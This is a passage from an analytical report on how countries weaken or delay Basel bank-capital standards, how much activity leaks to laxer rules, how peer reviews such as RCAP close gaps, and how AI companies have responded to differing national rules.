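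**Derivatives with companies and public bodies.** If an airline uses a derivative to fix its fuel price, the CVA charge requires the bank on the other side to hold capital in case the airline's finances weaken. The EU exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and some public bodies from this charge.

The exemptions gave companies cheaper protection against price swings, which their treasurers valued, and also benefited banks with large derivatives businesses. Europe's association of corporate treasurers (EACT) sent its letter *CVA risk capital charge exemption for non-financial counterparties* (2014) to the EBA's chairman eighteen days before the Committee published its grade. Risk.net's *EU banks’ CVA capital to triple if exemptions axed* reports an EBA study in which the median bank's charge would be 3.06 times as high without the exemptions. Seven banks would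 lose more than two percentage points of capital.

The Commission pointed out in 2014 that the Committee had just decided to make major changes to the CVA rule. The Committee did revise it, but without adding Europe's exemption. The EBA recommended bringing the charge back into line with banks' actual risk, partly to restore consistency with Basel. Risk.net's *EU capital revamp paves way for corporate CVA charge* describes regulators' next attempt, a draft directive that would have let national supervisors override the exemption. Almost four years after the Committee's verdict, the same site's *Staying alive* called the exemption "the deviation that will not die". It was still in place in October 2025, when the EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS on CVA Risk of Securities Financing Transactions* noted that exempt transactions stay outside the charge unless a bank chooses to include them.

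More than ten years after the grade, the EU still had all three exceptions in some form. Only one had clearly stopped being a breach, because the Committee dropped the requirement.

Quaglia's theory explains the small-firm factor better than the other two exceptions. Governments themselves gained, as borrowers, from the treatment of their bonds, so small banks did not have to lobby them. The derivatives exception benefited big banks and their corporate customers, not the local lenders at the centre of Quaglia's account. The Commission observed that most European banks do much less derivatives business than the large ones in the review. We can find all three exceptions by asking which borrowers or customers would face higher prices, but only the small-firm factor by asking which small banks would lose.

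### The exceptions of 2024

Quaglia uses only four cases, and she developed her theory from the same cases she uses to support it. Final Basel III is a fairer test because the EU wrote its version after her article appeared.

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Commission promised to strengthen the rules without a significant overall rise in capital. The European Banking Authority had estimated the full standard would raise banks' minimum requirements by 18.5%. The Commission expected its version to raise them by 6.4% to 8.4% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from choices the standard leaves to each country, not divergence from it. For example, the EU used one of these choices to ignore banks' past losses when calculating the operational-risk requirement.

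Most of the exceptions again favour domestic borrowers. Few European companies have a credit rating, and the standard gives most unrated companies a weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use 65% when calculating the output floor if their own models estimate the borrower's yearly chance of default at 0.5% or less.

The bank from the first section has risk-weighted assets of $320 million under its own model, and the standard's floor raises this to $435 million. If all its company borrowers qualified for the 65% weight, the total under fixed weights would fall from $600 million to $460 million, and the floor would fall to $333.5 million. The floor would then add $13.5 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets instead of $115 million.

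Member states may also allow a risk weight of 10% on the safest part of low-risk mortgages, where the standard sets 20%. Infrastructure projects keep a discount that the EU introduced in 2019. For cooperative banking groups, which had benefited from the 2013 law, the home country can also choose to apply the floor to the group as a whole rather than to each bank.

Anyone who had listed who benefited in 2013 would have had a good chance of predicting which borrowers would be favoured in 2024, though probably not the exact clauses. But the list would have missed the market-risk rule, because its postponement had little to do with small firms or home buyers. The EU postponed it because of competition with American banks.

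Many of the new exceptions have an end date, and legislators may extend the main ones by no more than four years. These dates are weak evidence that the exceptions will end, because the relief for government bonds in another member state's currency was also temporary, and the EU brought it back.

The EU may also go from delaying the market-risk rule to diverging from it. The Commission has used up its power to postpone the rule. But if other countries' rules differ significantly, the 2024 regulation still lets it reduce parts of the requirement for up to three years by multiplying them by a number between zero and one.

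### Countries with little say in the standard

Scholars first used domestic costs to explain compliance in countries that had to accept standards written elsewhere. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) examines Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997-98. None of them had a seat on the Basel Committee at the time, but the International Monetary Fund and foreign investors expected them to adopt Western standards. Openly refusing would have been expensive, but so would complying in practice, because many local banks and companies were too weak to survive it.

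Walter uses the term "mock compliance" for cases where a government adopts a standard and displays the outward signs of it, while banks, companies or supervisors carry on much as before. For example, a supervisor might have strict rules on recognising bad loans but allow a struggling bank to ignore them. Walter expects mock compliance where real compliance is costly for local firms and hard for outsiders to observe. Publishing economic statistics on schedule costs firms little and is easy to check, so governments tend to do it. It is much harder to tell from abroad whether a bank has classified its bad loans honestly.

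Rich members of the Committee can do this too. Hyoung-Kyu Chey's 2006 article on Japan describes "cosmetic compliance" with the Basel accord between 1998 and 2003. Japanese banks reported adequate capital ratios in those years partly by counting large expected tax savings as capital, though they could collect those savings only if they later made profits.

The RCAP grades can't reveal mock compliance because they cover only the text of the rules. Reviewers could find the EU's exceptions because the EU wrote them into law.

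*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), by Emily Jones and colleagues, examines poorer countries outside the Committee. The Basel standards were not designed for these countries, which never promised to adopt them, and many have few supervisors and simple banking systems. Many have still adopted at least part of Basel II or III. The book attributes this largely to concern for reputation. Politicians want to attract foreign investors, local banks want foreign supervisors to let them expand abroad, and regulators want the respect of their peers and of the International Monetary Fund.

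Results differed widely across three of their African cases. Rwanda wanted to become a regional financial centre and moved quickly to adopt the standards, despite having a small banking sector. Angola adopted rules that would reassure foreign banks but enforced them weakly against banks with political connections. Ethiopia adopted very little, as it did not admit foreign banks at the time and used its own banks to direct credit to state priorities.

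These case studies can't show how common each outcome is, but they suggest that reputation is a good reason to expect a country to adopt a rule on paper and a much weaker reason to expect its banks to change their behaviour. A country concerned about its reputation can reach the fourth rung of the adoption ladder, where a rule is in force, without reaching the fifth.

### Rival explanations

By the end of 2014, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada had all received the top grade, according to Bruegel. The United States was one notch lower and the EU two. This is the opposite of what some scholars expect, which is that powerful countries comply most easily because they can shape international standards to suit themselves. Market power may instead help a country live with a bad grade, since foreign banks and investors can't easily avoid such a large market. After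 the EU's grade came out, leaders of the main groups in its Parliament dismissed the Committee as "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency".

China doesn't fit this version well, because it had a huge banking system and still received the top grade. Some of the top grades also reflect corrections that countries made during their reviews. And a forecaster can't use a country's power to identify which clause is at risk. At most, it helps in estimating how likely the country is to back down once reviewers have found a problem.

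Bruegel says that even the EU has to consider the influence it loses by making exceptions to agreed standards. It quotes a senior policymaker as saying that "compliance is influence", meaning that members listen more to a jurisdiction that applies what it has agreed to. The EU could criticise American delays over Basel II from a strong position, but it lost that advantage with Basel III. Still, the loss of influence evidently wasn't enough to make legislators repeal the exceptions.

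Another theory explains resistance by the number of veto points, the bodies that can each block a rule. The United States and the EU both have many, which may help explain why both have had trouble. But the number hardly changed between the two accords, so it can't explain why the Americans struggled with Basel II and the Europeans with Basel III. The number of veto points is probably more useful for predicting delay. In 2006, for instance, two of the American agencies had doubts about a rule that the Federal Reserve was keen to finish.

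Dependence on foreign markets explains the African cases fairly well. It explains Türkiye less well, because Turkish banks borrow heavily abroad, yet the country had none of the final Basel III standards fully in effect in September 2025.

None of these theories explains the American exceptions of 2014. The two parts of the American rules that received the worst grades departed from Basel because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had banned the use of credit ratings. No lobby of small banks had asked for the ban. A clause that conflicts with an existing statute is at risk even if nobody objects to its substance, because regulators can't change the statute.

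### A checklist of predictors

The first five predictors in the table help identify clauses that a country will weaken or delay. The last three describe the country and are more useful for estimating whether it will adopt the standard at all, how late, and whether it will correct its rules under pressure. Every predictor fails in at least one important case, so a forecaster should use them to adjust a base rate, not replace it.

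| Predictor | A case it explains | A case it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The clause hurts domestic firms that had little influence on the standard | EU rules on the capital of savings and cooperative banks | American opposition to final Basel III, in which the largest banks were prominent |
| The clause raises costs for small firms, home buyers, large companies or the state | EU relief for small-firm loans, mortgages and company derivatives | EU delay of the market-risk rule |
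| Foreign competitors don't yet follow the clause | EU delay of the market-risk rule | EU relief for small-firm loans, a mostly local business |
| The clause conflicts with an existing domestic statute | American rules on securitisation | EU exemption from the CVA charge |
| Domestic law applies the standard to more firms than it was written for | EU relief for small-firm loans, which large banks can also use | EU adoption of Basel II, which covered all banks and met little resistance |
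| Outsiders can't easily see what firms do (predicts adoption on paper only) | Bank supervision in East Asia after 1998 | EU exceptions, which are openly written into law |
| The country needs foreign investors or banking links (predicts adoption) | Rwanda | Türkiye and final Basel III |
| The country has a very large market (predicts that it will tolerate a bad grade) | The EU after 2014 | China, which received the top grade in 2013 |

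## Estimating how much activity moves to weaker rules

When a country adopts a rule late or weakens it, banks may still move little business there, even over several years. Officials and bankers often assume that they move a lot. Eurofi (2026), for instance, warns that differences in how countries apply Basel III encourage firms to shift activities to less regulated markets, but it offers no measurement. Economists' estimates of the shift range from barely noticeable to about a third of what a rule was meant to achieve, depending largely on how banks escape the rule.

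It can do so in three ways:

1. **Moving business abroad.** The bank lends more in countries with looser rules, or buys a bank there.
2. **Serving a strict market from a lax one.** The customers stay where they are, but a lender under another country's rules makes the loan.
3. **Exploiting choices within one rule.** The bank picks whichever permitted method gives the lowest requirement. No loan has to cross a border.

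The incentive for the first two depends on how much capital the bank saves. Suppose a $100 million loan has a risk weight of 100% in one country and 60% in another. At the 8% minimum, the bank needs $8 million of capital for the loan in the first country and $4.8 million in the second. If shareholders' money costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money, booking the loan in the second country saves $256,000 a year, or about a quarter of 1% of the loan. That could decide which bank wins a loan to a multinational company, but it wouldn't cover the cost of opening an office abroad to lend to small businesses such as bakeries.

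The true saving may be smaller. *Do capital requirements and their international differences affect banks' profitability?* (Buchholz, Loeffler and Sigel, 2025) found no evidence that higher capital requirements reduced profits at American and European banks between 2019 and 2024, although differences between countries could still matter.

### Moving business abroad

The broadest evidence comes from Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*. They tracked the foreign claims (loans, bonds and other financial assets) of banks from 26 countries on borrowers in 120 countries from 1996 to 2007. They compared the yearly growth of those claims with the strictness of the rules in the lending and borrowing countries, using scores from worldwide surveys of bank regulators. They also controlled for factors such as wealth, distance, a shared language and permanent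 differences between countries.

Claims grew by 2.89% a year on average. Growth was 1.05 percentage points higher if the lender's home country had capital rules one standard deviation stricter (a standard deviation measures how widely countries typically differ), and 0.77 points lower if the borrower's country did. Rules one standard deviation stricter in the lender's country and one standard deviation laxer in the borrower's would together add 1.82 points a year. After five years, claims would be nearly 10% larger than otherwise.

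An extra 1.82 points is large compared with average growth of 2.89%. But growth rates varied between pairs of countries and from year to year, with a standard deviation of more than 11 points, so a forecaster couldn't predict the flow between two particular countries from their capital rules.

Lax rules also attracted considerably more money to countries that were rich or had strong property and creditor rights. In a separate calculation, total inflows grew about six percentage points faster where creditor rights were one standard deviation stronger, several times the effect of lenient capital rules. Banks apparently want light regulation in countries where they can still take a defaulting borrower to court.

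The main weakness is that causation could run the other way, since a government may change its rules in response to money flowing in or out. Houston and colleagues tried to isolate differences in regulation that capital flows could not have caused, using country characteristics such as latitude and ethnic diversity. But the method works only if those characteristics affect bank lending through regulation alone, which is hard to believe of latitude.

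Their data also stop before the financial crisis. Temesvary (2023), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, studied the most internationally active American banks through 2013. Across 82 countries, these banks were more likely to enter markets with looser capital and disclosure requirements. Ichiue pointed out in a presentation that earlier work relied heavily on a single survey index. The presentation, which covered the years after 2007, instead used a newer survey of rules on international business. Regulatory changes could account for about half of the fall in banks' foreign claims relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013, and rules in the banks' home countries mattered more than those in host countries. So when many home regulators tightened their rules on foreign business after the crisis, banks reduced that business.

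### Does the business that moves become riskier?

A bank may go abroad because its home regulator forbids something harmless and profitable, or because it wants to take risks that someone else will pay for. The total amount of banking that moves abroad doesn't show which reason applies.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Taboada, 2015) describes a test of the two explanations by Taboada and Andrew Karolyi, who examined 916 cross-border purchases of banks between 1995 and 2012 and 7,297 domestic ones. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter capital requirements, stronger supervision and more restrictions on what banks may do, as the arbitrage theory predicts. But they didn't seek out the countries with the weakest regulation, and share prices rose more when the buyer came from a strict country. Taboada takes this as support for the benign explanation, in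 which the buyer escapes costly restrictions and brings better supervision with it.

The finding about where buyers went is more convincing than the finding about share prices. Share prices measure what shareholders expect to gain, and shareholders also gain when a bank can leave its losses to foreign taxpayers. The price reactions also cover only a short period around each announcement, and investors before 2008 were not good at spotting dangerous banks.

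Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, reached a more worrying conclusion by looking at which firms got loans. Western banks own most of the banking system in central and eastern Europe, and the dominant parent bank varies from town to town. In the Czech Republic, for example, one town might depend on a subsidiary of an Austrian bank and another on a subsidiary of a Belgian one. The study compared about 9,600 firms across 16 countries to see which ones banks had refused loans or discouraged from applying. It treated firms without audited accounts as riskier borrowers.

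Unaudited firms were less likely to have their applications rejected where the local banks' parents faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home. An unaudited firm in a town at the 75th percentile of home-country strictness was 6.9% less likely to be rejected than one in a town at the 25th percentile. Audited firms saw no such difference.

The result was much weaker for capital rules, where the main test found no significant effect. A significant effect appeared only where home supervision was also poor, and only under one of three ways of weighting the local banks. In that version, an unaudited firm was 58.6% less likely to be refused, but this estimate is too far from the other results to rely on. In the published abstract, Ongena and colleagues say that capital requirements matter "to a lesser degree". They also could not see which bank each firm had dealt with, so they inferred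 it from the branches in town. An unaudited firm isn't necessarily a bad borrower, either.

Newer work tends to support Taboada's view. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Real Effects*, found that when regulators curbed a banking group's risk-taking in one place, its subsidiaries elsewhere offered firms better loan terms. The extra credit went mostly to good firms and to firms the group already knew, and these borrowers invested more and earned higher profits. Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*, studied which office each bank used to book its share of large loans made jointly by several banks. Banks responded more to regulation when the borrower was transparent, which makes sense for booking decisions because any office can assess a company whose finances are easy to read.

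The studies provide good evidence that strict home rules push some business abroad, but fairly weak evidence that strict capital rules make this business more dangerous. Restrictions on activities are a more plausible cause of harm, because a bank that is barred from an activity at home has to go elsewhere to do it, while a bank facing a higher capital requirement can stay and pay the extra cost.

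### Lending into a strict market from outside

Foreign banks can operate in a country through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital, and the host country regulates it like any local bank. A branch is part of the parent, so the parent's home country sets its capital requirement. Two banks in London can therefore compete for the same borrower under different countries' capital rules.

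Britain provided an unusually good test of how much activity moves to weaker rules. From 1998 to 2007 its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, from 8% to 23%. It based these ratios mainly on a bank's organisation and systems rather than the state of its loans, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of bad lending. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) compared 104 banks under these requirements with 173 foreign branches that instead followed their home countries' requirements, typically 8%.

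A one-point rise in a regulated bank's capital requirement reduced the growth of its lending to companies by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. To measure how the branches responded, the researchers compared each branch with a group of regulated banks that lent to the same industries, and looked only at changes in lending that new capital requirements had caused. For every 1% that the regulated group cut its lending, the branch lent about 3% more.

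That doesn't mean the branches replaced three times what the banks had cut, because branches were much smaller. The share they replaced, called leakage, is:

leakage = branch response × (average branch ÷ average bank) × (number of branches ÷ number of banks)

The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of lending and the average branch £0.63 billion.

| | Regulated banks | Foreign branches |
|---|---|---|
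| Number | 104 | 173 |
| Average lending | £9.5 billion | £0.63 billion |
| Total lending | £988 billion | £109 billion |
| Change when regulated banks cut lending by 1% | −£9.9 billion | +£3.3 billion |

Leakage is 3.3 ÷ 9.9, or about 33% (the published figure is 32.9% because of rounding). If a one-point rise in requirements cuts regulated lending by 7%, the banks withdraw about £69 billion and the branches add £23 billion, so total lending falls by £46 billion. To get the full £69 billion reduction, a regulator would have to raise requirements by about one and a half points.

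The branch response ranges from 2.74 to 3.27 across the six versions of the calculation, which gives leakage of 30% to 36%. The uncertainty is wider than that range because each estimate has its own margin of error. The figure also leaves out loans made directly from abroad and money that companies raise by selling bonds, so Aiyar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound. On the other hand, the regulator was changing requirements one bank at a time, and a bank that alone faces a higher requirement may cut back more than if all its regulated competitors faced the same increase.

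Some of the leakage happens within banking groups. In a companion paper, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from one to the other. They also found significant leakage from competition between unrelated banks, so forcing every foreign bank to choose one legal form would not stop all of the leakage.

A foreign bank's branch follows its home country's rules, whether they are looser or stricter than the host's, so stricter rules at home can also reduce its lending abroad. *On a tight leash* (Danisewicz, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts, 2015) found that when foreign banks' home countries tightened capital requirements, the growth of their British branches' lending to other banks fell by 6.3 percentage points more than that of their British subsidiaries.

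A third is probably too high as a general estimate, because London had more foreign branches than regulated banks, and few countries are that open. Buch and Goldberg (2017), in *Cross-Border Prudential Policy Spillovers*, combined results from many countries and found that one country's bank rules did not have large effects on loan growth elsewhere, on average. They think this understates the full effect, because their results capture changes in existing lending better than decisions to enter or leave a market, and because relatively few countries were using such policies at the time. For a country that isn't a financial centre, well below a third seems a sensible starting point. The size of the exempt group is the first thing to check, because the formula makes leakage proportional to it. With half as many branches and the same response, leakage would have been about 17%.

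### Choosing within one rule

The third route doesn't need uneven adoption at all, since banks' own models can give different answers under identical rules.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), mentioned earlier, compared how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. A bank with a capital ratio of 10% on a common benchmark could report as little as 8% or as much as 12%, depending on its model. At those extremes, a bank with $10 million of capital would report risk-weighted assets of $125 million or $83 million, though most banks were closer together. Estimates were most consistent for companies and least consistent for governments, probably in part because governments rarely default.

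A second part of the exercise, using supervisory data from more than 100 banks, found that most of the variation in risk weights came from real differences in what banks owned. Modelling accounted for a smaller but still material part.

A later study, the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), used banks' actual loans to households and small firms instead of a common set of borrowers. Averaged over 35 banks, the predicted default rate was reasonably close to the actual one. At individual banks, the gap was much wider, predictions of how much a bank would lose after a default were worse, and some estimates had no empirical support.

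Neither exercise can distinguish a bank that manipulates its model from one that makes an honest mistake. The best evidence on that question is from Germany, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own default estimates affected its capital requirements for some loans but not for others.

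Many firms had borrowed from two such banks, so the banks' estimates for the same firm could be compared. Both banks estimated the probability that the firm would default within the next year, but only one would save capital by giving a low estimate. That bank's estimate was 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical firm by 12.5% to 17.5%.

Several details make an innocent explanation unlikely. Interest rates on the loans with low estimates were similar to or higher than those on the other loans, which suggests that loan officers knew the risk. The understatement was larger at banks short of capital, and for borrowers where a small change in the estimate saved the most. It was worst in loans made after the reform, and banks did not simply lower their existing estimates when a portfolio switched to the new method. The models may therefore have got worse at measuring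 risk once bankers had a reason to lend where the models were too optimistic.

If these banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital for the loans. The large banks that adopted models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and Behn and colleagues conclude that these large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones. The study covers one country, and its data end in 2012, before final Basel III introduced the output floor and other limits on models.

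The 76% and the 33% from London measure different things, so nobody can rank the routes by comparing them. But the German result is a reason not to judge a standard only by how uniformly countries adopt it. Even a forecaster who expects every country to copy a rule faithfully should ask how much firms can decide for themselves.

### What AI companies have done

For AI, companies have responded to differences between countries' rules in documented cases, but there is no estimate of how much activity has moved. Most of these cases involve privacy, competition, copyright or export law, because the severe-risk duty had barely come into force anywhere when they happened.

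**Withholding products.** The best-documented response to strict rules is to leave a country out.

| Product | Where the company held it back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | EU, May to July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU, October 2024 to spring 2025 | The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | EU, from September 2024 | Unpredictable European regulation, mainly on personal data |
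| Tencent's HunyuanVideo | EU, United Kingdom and South Korea, from December 2024 | None in the licence |

This resembles the first banking route because the company is choosing where to do business. Temesvary found American banks entering lax markets, while these companies were staying out of strict ones. Their stated reasons may be incomplete. A company that wants a law changed benefits from blaming it for a delay, and one that isn't ready to launch can use the law as an excuse.

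Meta's licence also allowed the second route. It barred European companies from using the image-reading models but let people in Europe use products that companies elsewhere had built with them.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained an AI model there on rented servers with Nvidia chips. American export controls made such chips hard to get in China. This is the clearest case of AI development moving abroad to escape a rule, although the rule did not concern the model's safety.

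A British court case shows that the place of training can matter even when a company never moves. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for using its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. That November, the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy, so Stability could offer it to British customers. This is close to the second banking route, although nobody established that Stability had trained abroad to avoid British law. EU legislators anticipated this problem and wrote in the preamble to the AI Act that companies offering general-purpose models in the Union should respect its copyright rules wherever they did the training.

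**Choosing where to incorporate.** It is easier to find AI companies that have threatened to move because of safety rules than companies that have done so. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. The start-up behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI, not to safety rules. Moving its headquarters would do little to help a company avoid the AI Act, because the Act's duties depend on where the company offers its model.

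**Open weights.** In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights of its R1 model remained available to download, and American companies were soon running the model on their own servers. The order did what a privacy regulator wanted, since those copies sent no data to DeepSeek, but it would have done almost nothing for a regulator worried about what the model itself could do. The nearest banking parallel is foreign banks' branches in London, but a home supervisor can give those branches orders, while a developer can't recall weights that someone has already downloaded.

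**Designing around a threshold.** The strongest example of this third route is Nvidia's response to American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed reduced to 400, below the limit. A year later the American government rewrote the rule to cover the A800, and Nvidia designed another chip for the new limits.

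AI companies also appear to have used categories in this way. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but called it experimental, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may well have been right, but as with the German banks, the company making the classification benefits from it, and outsiders have less information to check it.

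### What remains conjecture

Developers could try to stay under the computing thresholds in laws on AI models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A developer could train a model to just below a threshold, or put more computing power into running the model than into training it.

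The last of these would be hard to recognise as avoidance. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, likely because newer techniques gave better results for the money. A cluster of models just below a threshold would be better evidence of avoidance, especially if it appeared only after a legislature had announced the threshold. The EU is partly protected because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risks.

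It is also conjecture that developers will move training or whole companies to escape the severe-risk duty, or that users will switch to exempt models in large numbers if the duty makes regulated models slower or more expensive. To settle the question about users, the London formula requires data on how much use regulated developers lose because of the rule, how quickly exempt developers grow in response, and how large the exempt group was to begin with. Banks had to report their lending to the authorities every quarter, but AI developers publish no comparable figures by country, and developers of open-weight models don't know how many copies are running. Until such data exist, a forecast should give separate probabilities for specific events, such as a major developer withholding a model from the EU and naming the severe-risk duty as the reason, instead of reusing the 33% figure.

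## Choosing monitoring that has closed gaps

Governments that share a standard can monitor one another by, for example, publishing a table of adoption dates, having experts read each other's laws, or putting the worst performers on a list that banks and investors consult. It is better to judge these methods by what countries changed afterwards, and whether they would have made those changes anyway, than by the regular reports they all produce, which are easy to mistake for progress.

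### Corrections before the grade

The RCAP reviews have the best record in banking of closing gaps. According to the Basel Committee, reviewers found more than 1,200 deviations in members' capital rules between 2012 and 2016, and members corrected most of them before the Committee published its grades. The later liquidity reviews found more than 200, and members corrected the vast majority. Counting the EU once, there were 19 sets of rules, with an average of more than 60 deviations each on capital and about 11 on liquidity.

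After the corrections, fifteen sets of capital rules received the top grade, three received the second-highest, and the EU's received the third-highest. No member's final grade for liquidity rules was below "largely compliant".

The timetable gives officials a strong reason to fix gaps. Under the Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a country sees its provisional grades in a confidential draft a few weeks before the cut-off date, while it can still raise the published ones. An annex lists the corrections, but the public never learns the provisional grades, so a regulator can fix an embarrassing omission quietly and take credit for its commitment to the standard.

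### China's ninety corrections

China's banking regulator issued its new capital rules in June 2012, and the Basel Committee began its review the following January. On 19 July 2013, the review's cut-off date, the regulator issued four notices that corrected about 90 of the problems, according to the Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013). The list of corrections runs to more than twenty pages and mixes important gaps with minor ones.

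| Original Chinese rule | After the notices |
|---|---|
| The capital floor for a bank using its own models lapsed three years after the regulator approved them | The floor stays in place |
| The rules gave no value for a multiplier on modelled credit risk | Banks multiply the modelled amount by 1.06, as Basel II required |
| Banks had to deduct cross-holdings of capital with other banks, but the rule did not clearly cover other financial firms | The deduction covers both |
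| The rules did not say where stakes in hedge funds and private equity belong | Banks must treat them as long-term holdings, not trading positions |

The bank from the first section has risk-weighted assets of $320 million under its own model. The 1.06 multiplier raises them to about $339 million and lowers the bank's capital ratio from 16.9% to 15.9%. The cross-holding rule matters because two firms that buy each other's shares can both report more capital without raising any new money.

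But no Chinese bank had permission to use its own models in July 2013, so the first two corrections had no immediate effect. They began to affect banks in April 2014, when the regulator approved the models of six large banks. A good time to correct a rule may be before it affects firms, because they have less reason to fight it then.

The regulator also chose to leave some deviations in place. Loans between Chinese banks had a fixed risk weight, which was stricter than the Basel standard as long as China's government had a high credit rating but would become too lenient if the rating fell. The disclosure rules did not require banks to break down their bad loans by industry or type of borrower. Both parts of the rules were graded "largely compliant", but China still received the top grade overall, so it had little reason to correct the remaining deviations.

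Moody's and Standard & Poor's both cut China's credit rating in 2017, which the assessors had worried might happen. The Basel Committee lists no follow-up peer assessment of China's capital rules, and the next review of Chinese risk weights is due in late 2029.

### Where review changed little

The reviews achieved much less when a deviation had political backing. The EU still had all three of its best-known exceptions more than ten years after its low grade.

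The American record is more mixed, but it shows that a review can still lead to changes after publication. After a review, members can report what they have done about the remaining findings. The American report for 2018, one of the Basel Committee's *RCAP jurisdictional assessments*, lists action on 30 findings from the 2014 review. The agencies addressed 19 of these with a joint rule in July 2015, seven months after the grade came out. Among other things, the rule forbids banks from choosing between their rating systems to get a lower capital requirement and requires internal auditors to check the systems every year.

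For the other 11 findings, the agencies pointed to questions in the work programmes their bank examiners use. For example, the Basel text requires a bank to spread its borrowers across risk grades without excessive concentration, and the examiners ask whether it does. This may work well in practice, but a question in a work programme is not clearly a binding rule, and an assessor applying the Handbook's seven criteria might not accept it as a correction.

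All 30 findings concern how banks run their internal rating systems, not the two parts of the American rules with the worst grades, where the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on credit ratings had forced the agencies to depart from the standard. The changes also stopped early. The United States' report for 2016, published by the Basel Committee, contained nothing new. The 2018 report didn't either, and it listed no plans for the remaining findings.

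These self-reports are weak evidence. The Basel Committee noted that national authorities wrote them and that it had not reviewed or evaluated the actions they described. The most recent ones on its list date from March 2019. Under the current Handbook, a country has to report only if it changes its rules, so one that does nothing doesn't have to report.

The Chinese, American and European cases suggest that much depends on who has the power to close a gap. China's regulator could issue binding notices on its own authority. The American agencies could rewrite their own rules on rating systems but could not repeal an act of Congress. In Europe, the Parliament and member governments that had just voted for the exceptions would have had to agree to remove them. Reviewers deal mainly with regulators, so it makes sense that reviews work best on gaps a regulator can close alone.

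### Two follow-up reviews

Sometimes the Committee sends a new team to recheck an old finding. This is a harder test than the original review, because the country has already received its grade and had years to act on the criticism. Neither of the best-documented follow-ups led to a higher grade.

The Basel Committee graded Japan's capital rules "compliant" in 2012. The Committee's first follow-up, *Follow-up assessment of Basel III risk-based capital regulations* (Basel Committee, 2016), found that Japan had since addressed some of the original findings and had introduced rules on capital buffers and on capital instruments that must absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble. The grade stayed at "compliant", which was already the highest. The review is also hard to credit for the buffer rules, because Basel III had always scheduled the main buffer to start in 2016.

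In 2015, the Basel Committee graded Mexico's version of the 30-day liquidity requirement compliant. Its *Follow-up assessment of Basel LCR regulations* (2023) lowered the overall grade to "largely compliant". The grade for the definition of liquid assets fell two notches, to "materially non-compliant".

Mexico had always let banks count Mexican government bonds in foreign currencies as top-quality liquid assets without limit, so it had not weakened its rule. The standard lets a bank count such bonds in full only up to the amount of each currency it might need in a crisis.

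Suppose a bank expects to need $100 million in a month of stress, $10 million of it in dollars. It holds $100 million of peso assets and $30 million of dollar bonds issued by the Mexican government. Under the Mexican rule, its liquidity ratio is 130%. Under the Basel standard, $10 million of the dollar bonds count in full and the other $20 million count at no more than half their value, so the ratio is at most 120%.

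In 2015 the assessors thought this deviation was unlikely to become material. By 2022, on the most conservative estimates, it was adding an average of 10.3 percentage points to the ratios of six large banks. It added 51.9 points at the most affected bank, and the average without that bank was 2.7 points. All six would still have met the 100% minimum under the Basel definition, and the assessors thought the danger to financial stability was limited.

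The Mexican authorities do not plan to change the rule, because they do not want to treat the government's foreign-currency bonds worse than its peso bonds. As in the EU, the exception benefits the state as a borrower. The follow-up did not close the gap, but it showed that the gap had widened without any change in the law, which a table of adoption dates would not have shown.

### Did the reviews cause the corrections?

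The Committee reviewed all its members, so there are no similar unreviewed countries to compare them with. Members might have corrected many of the 1,200 deviations without the reviews, as banks pointed out mistakes or regulators revised their rules.

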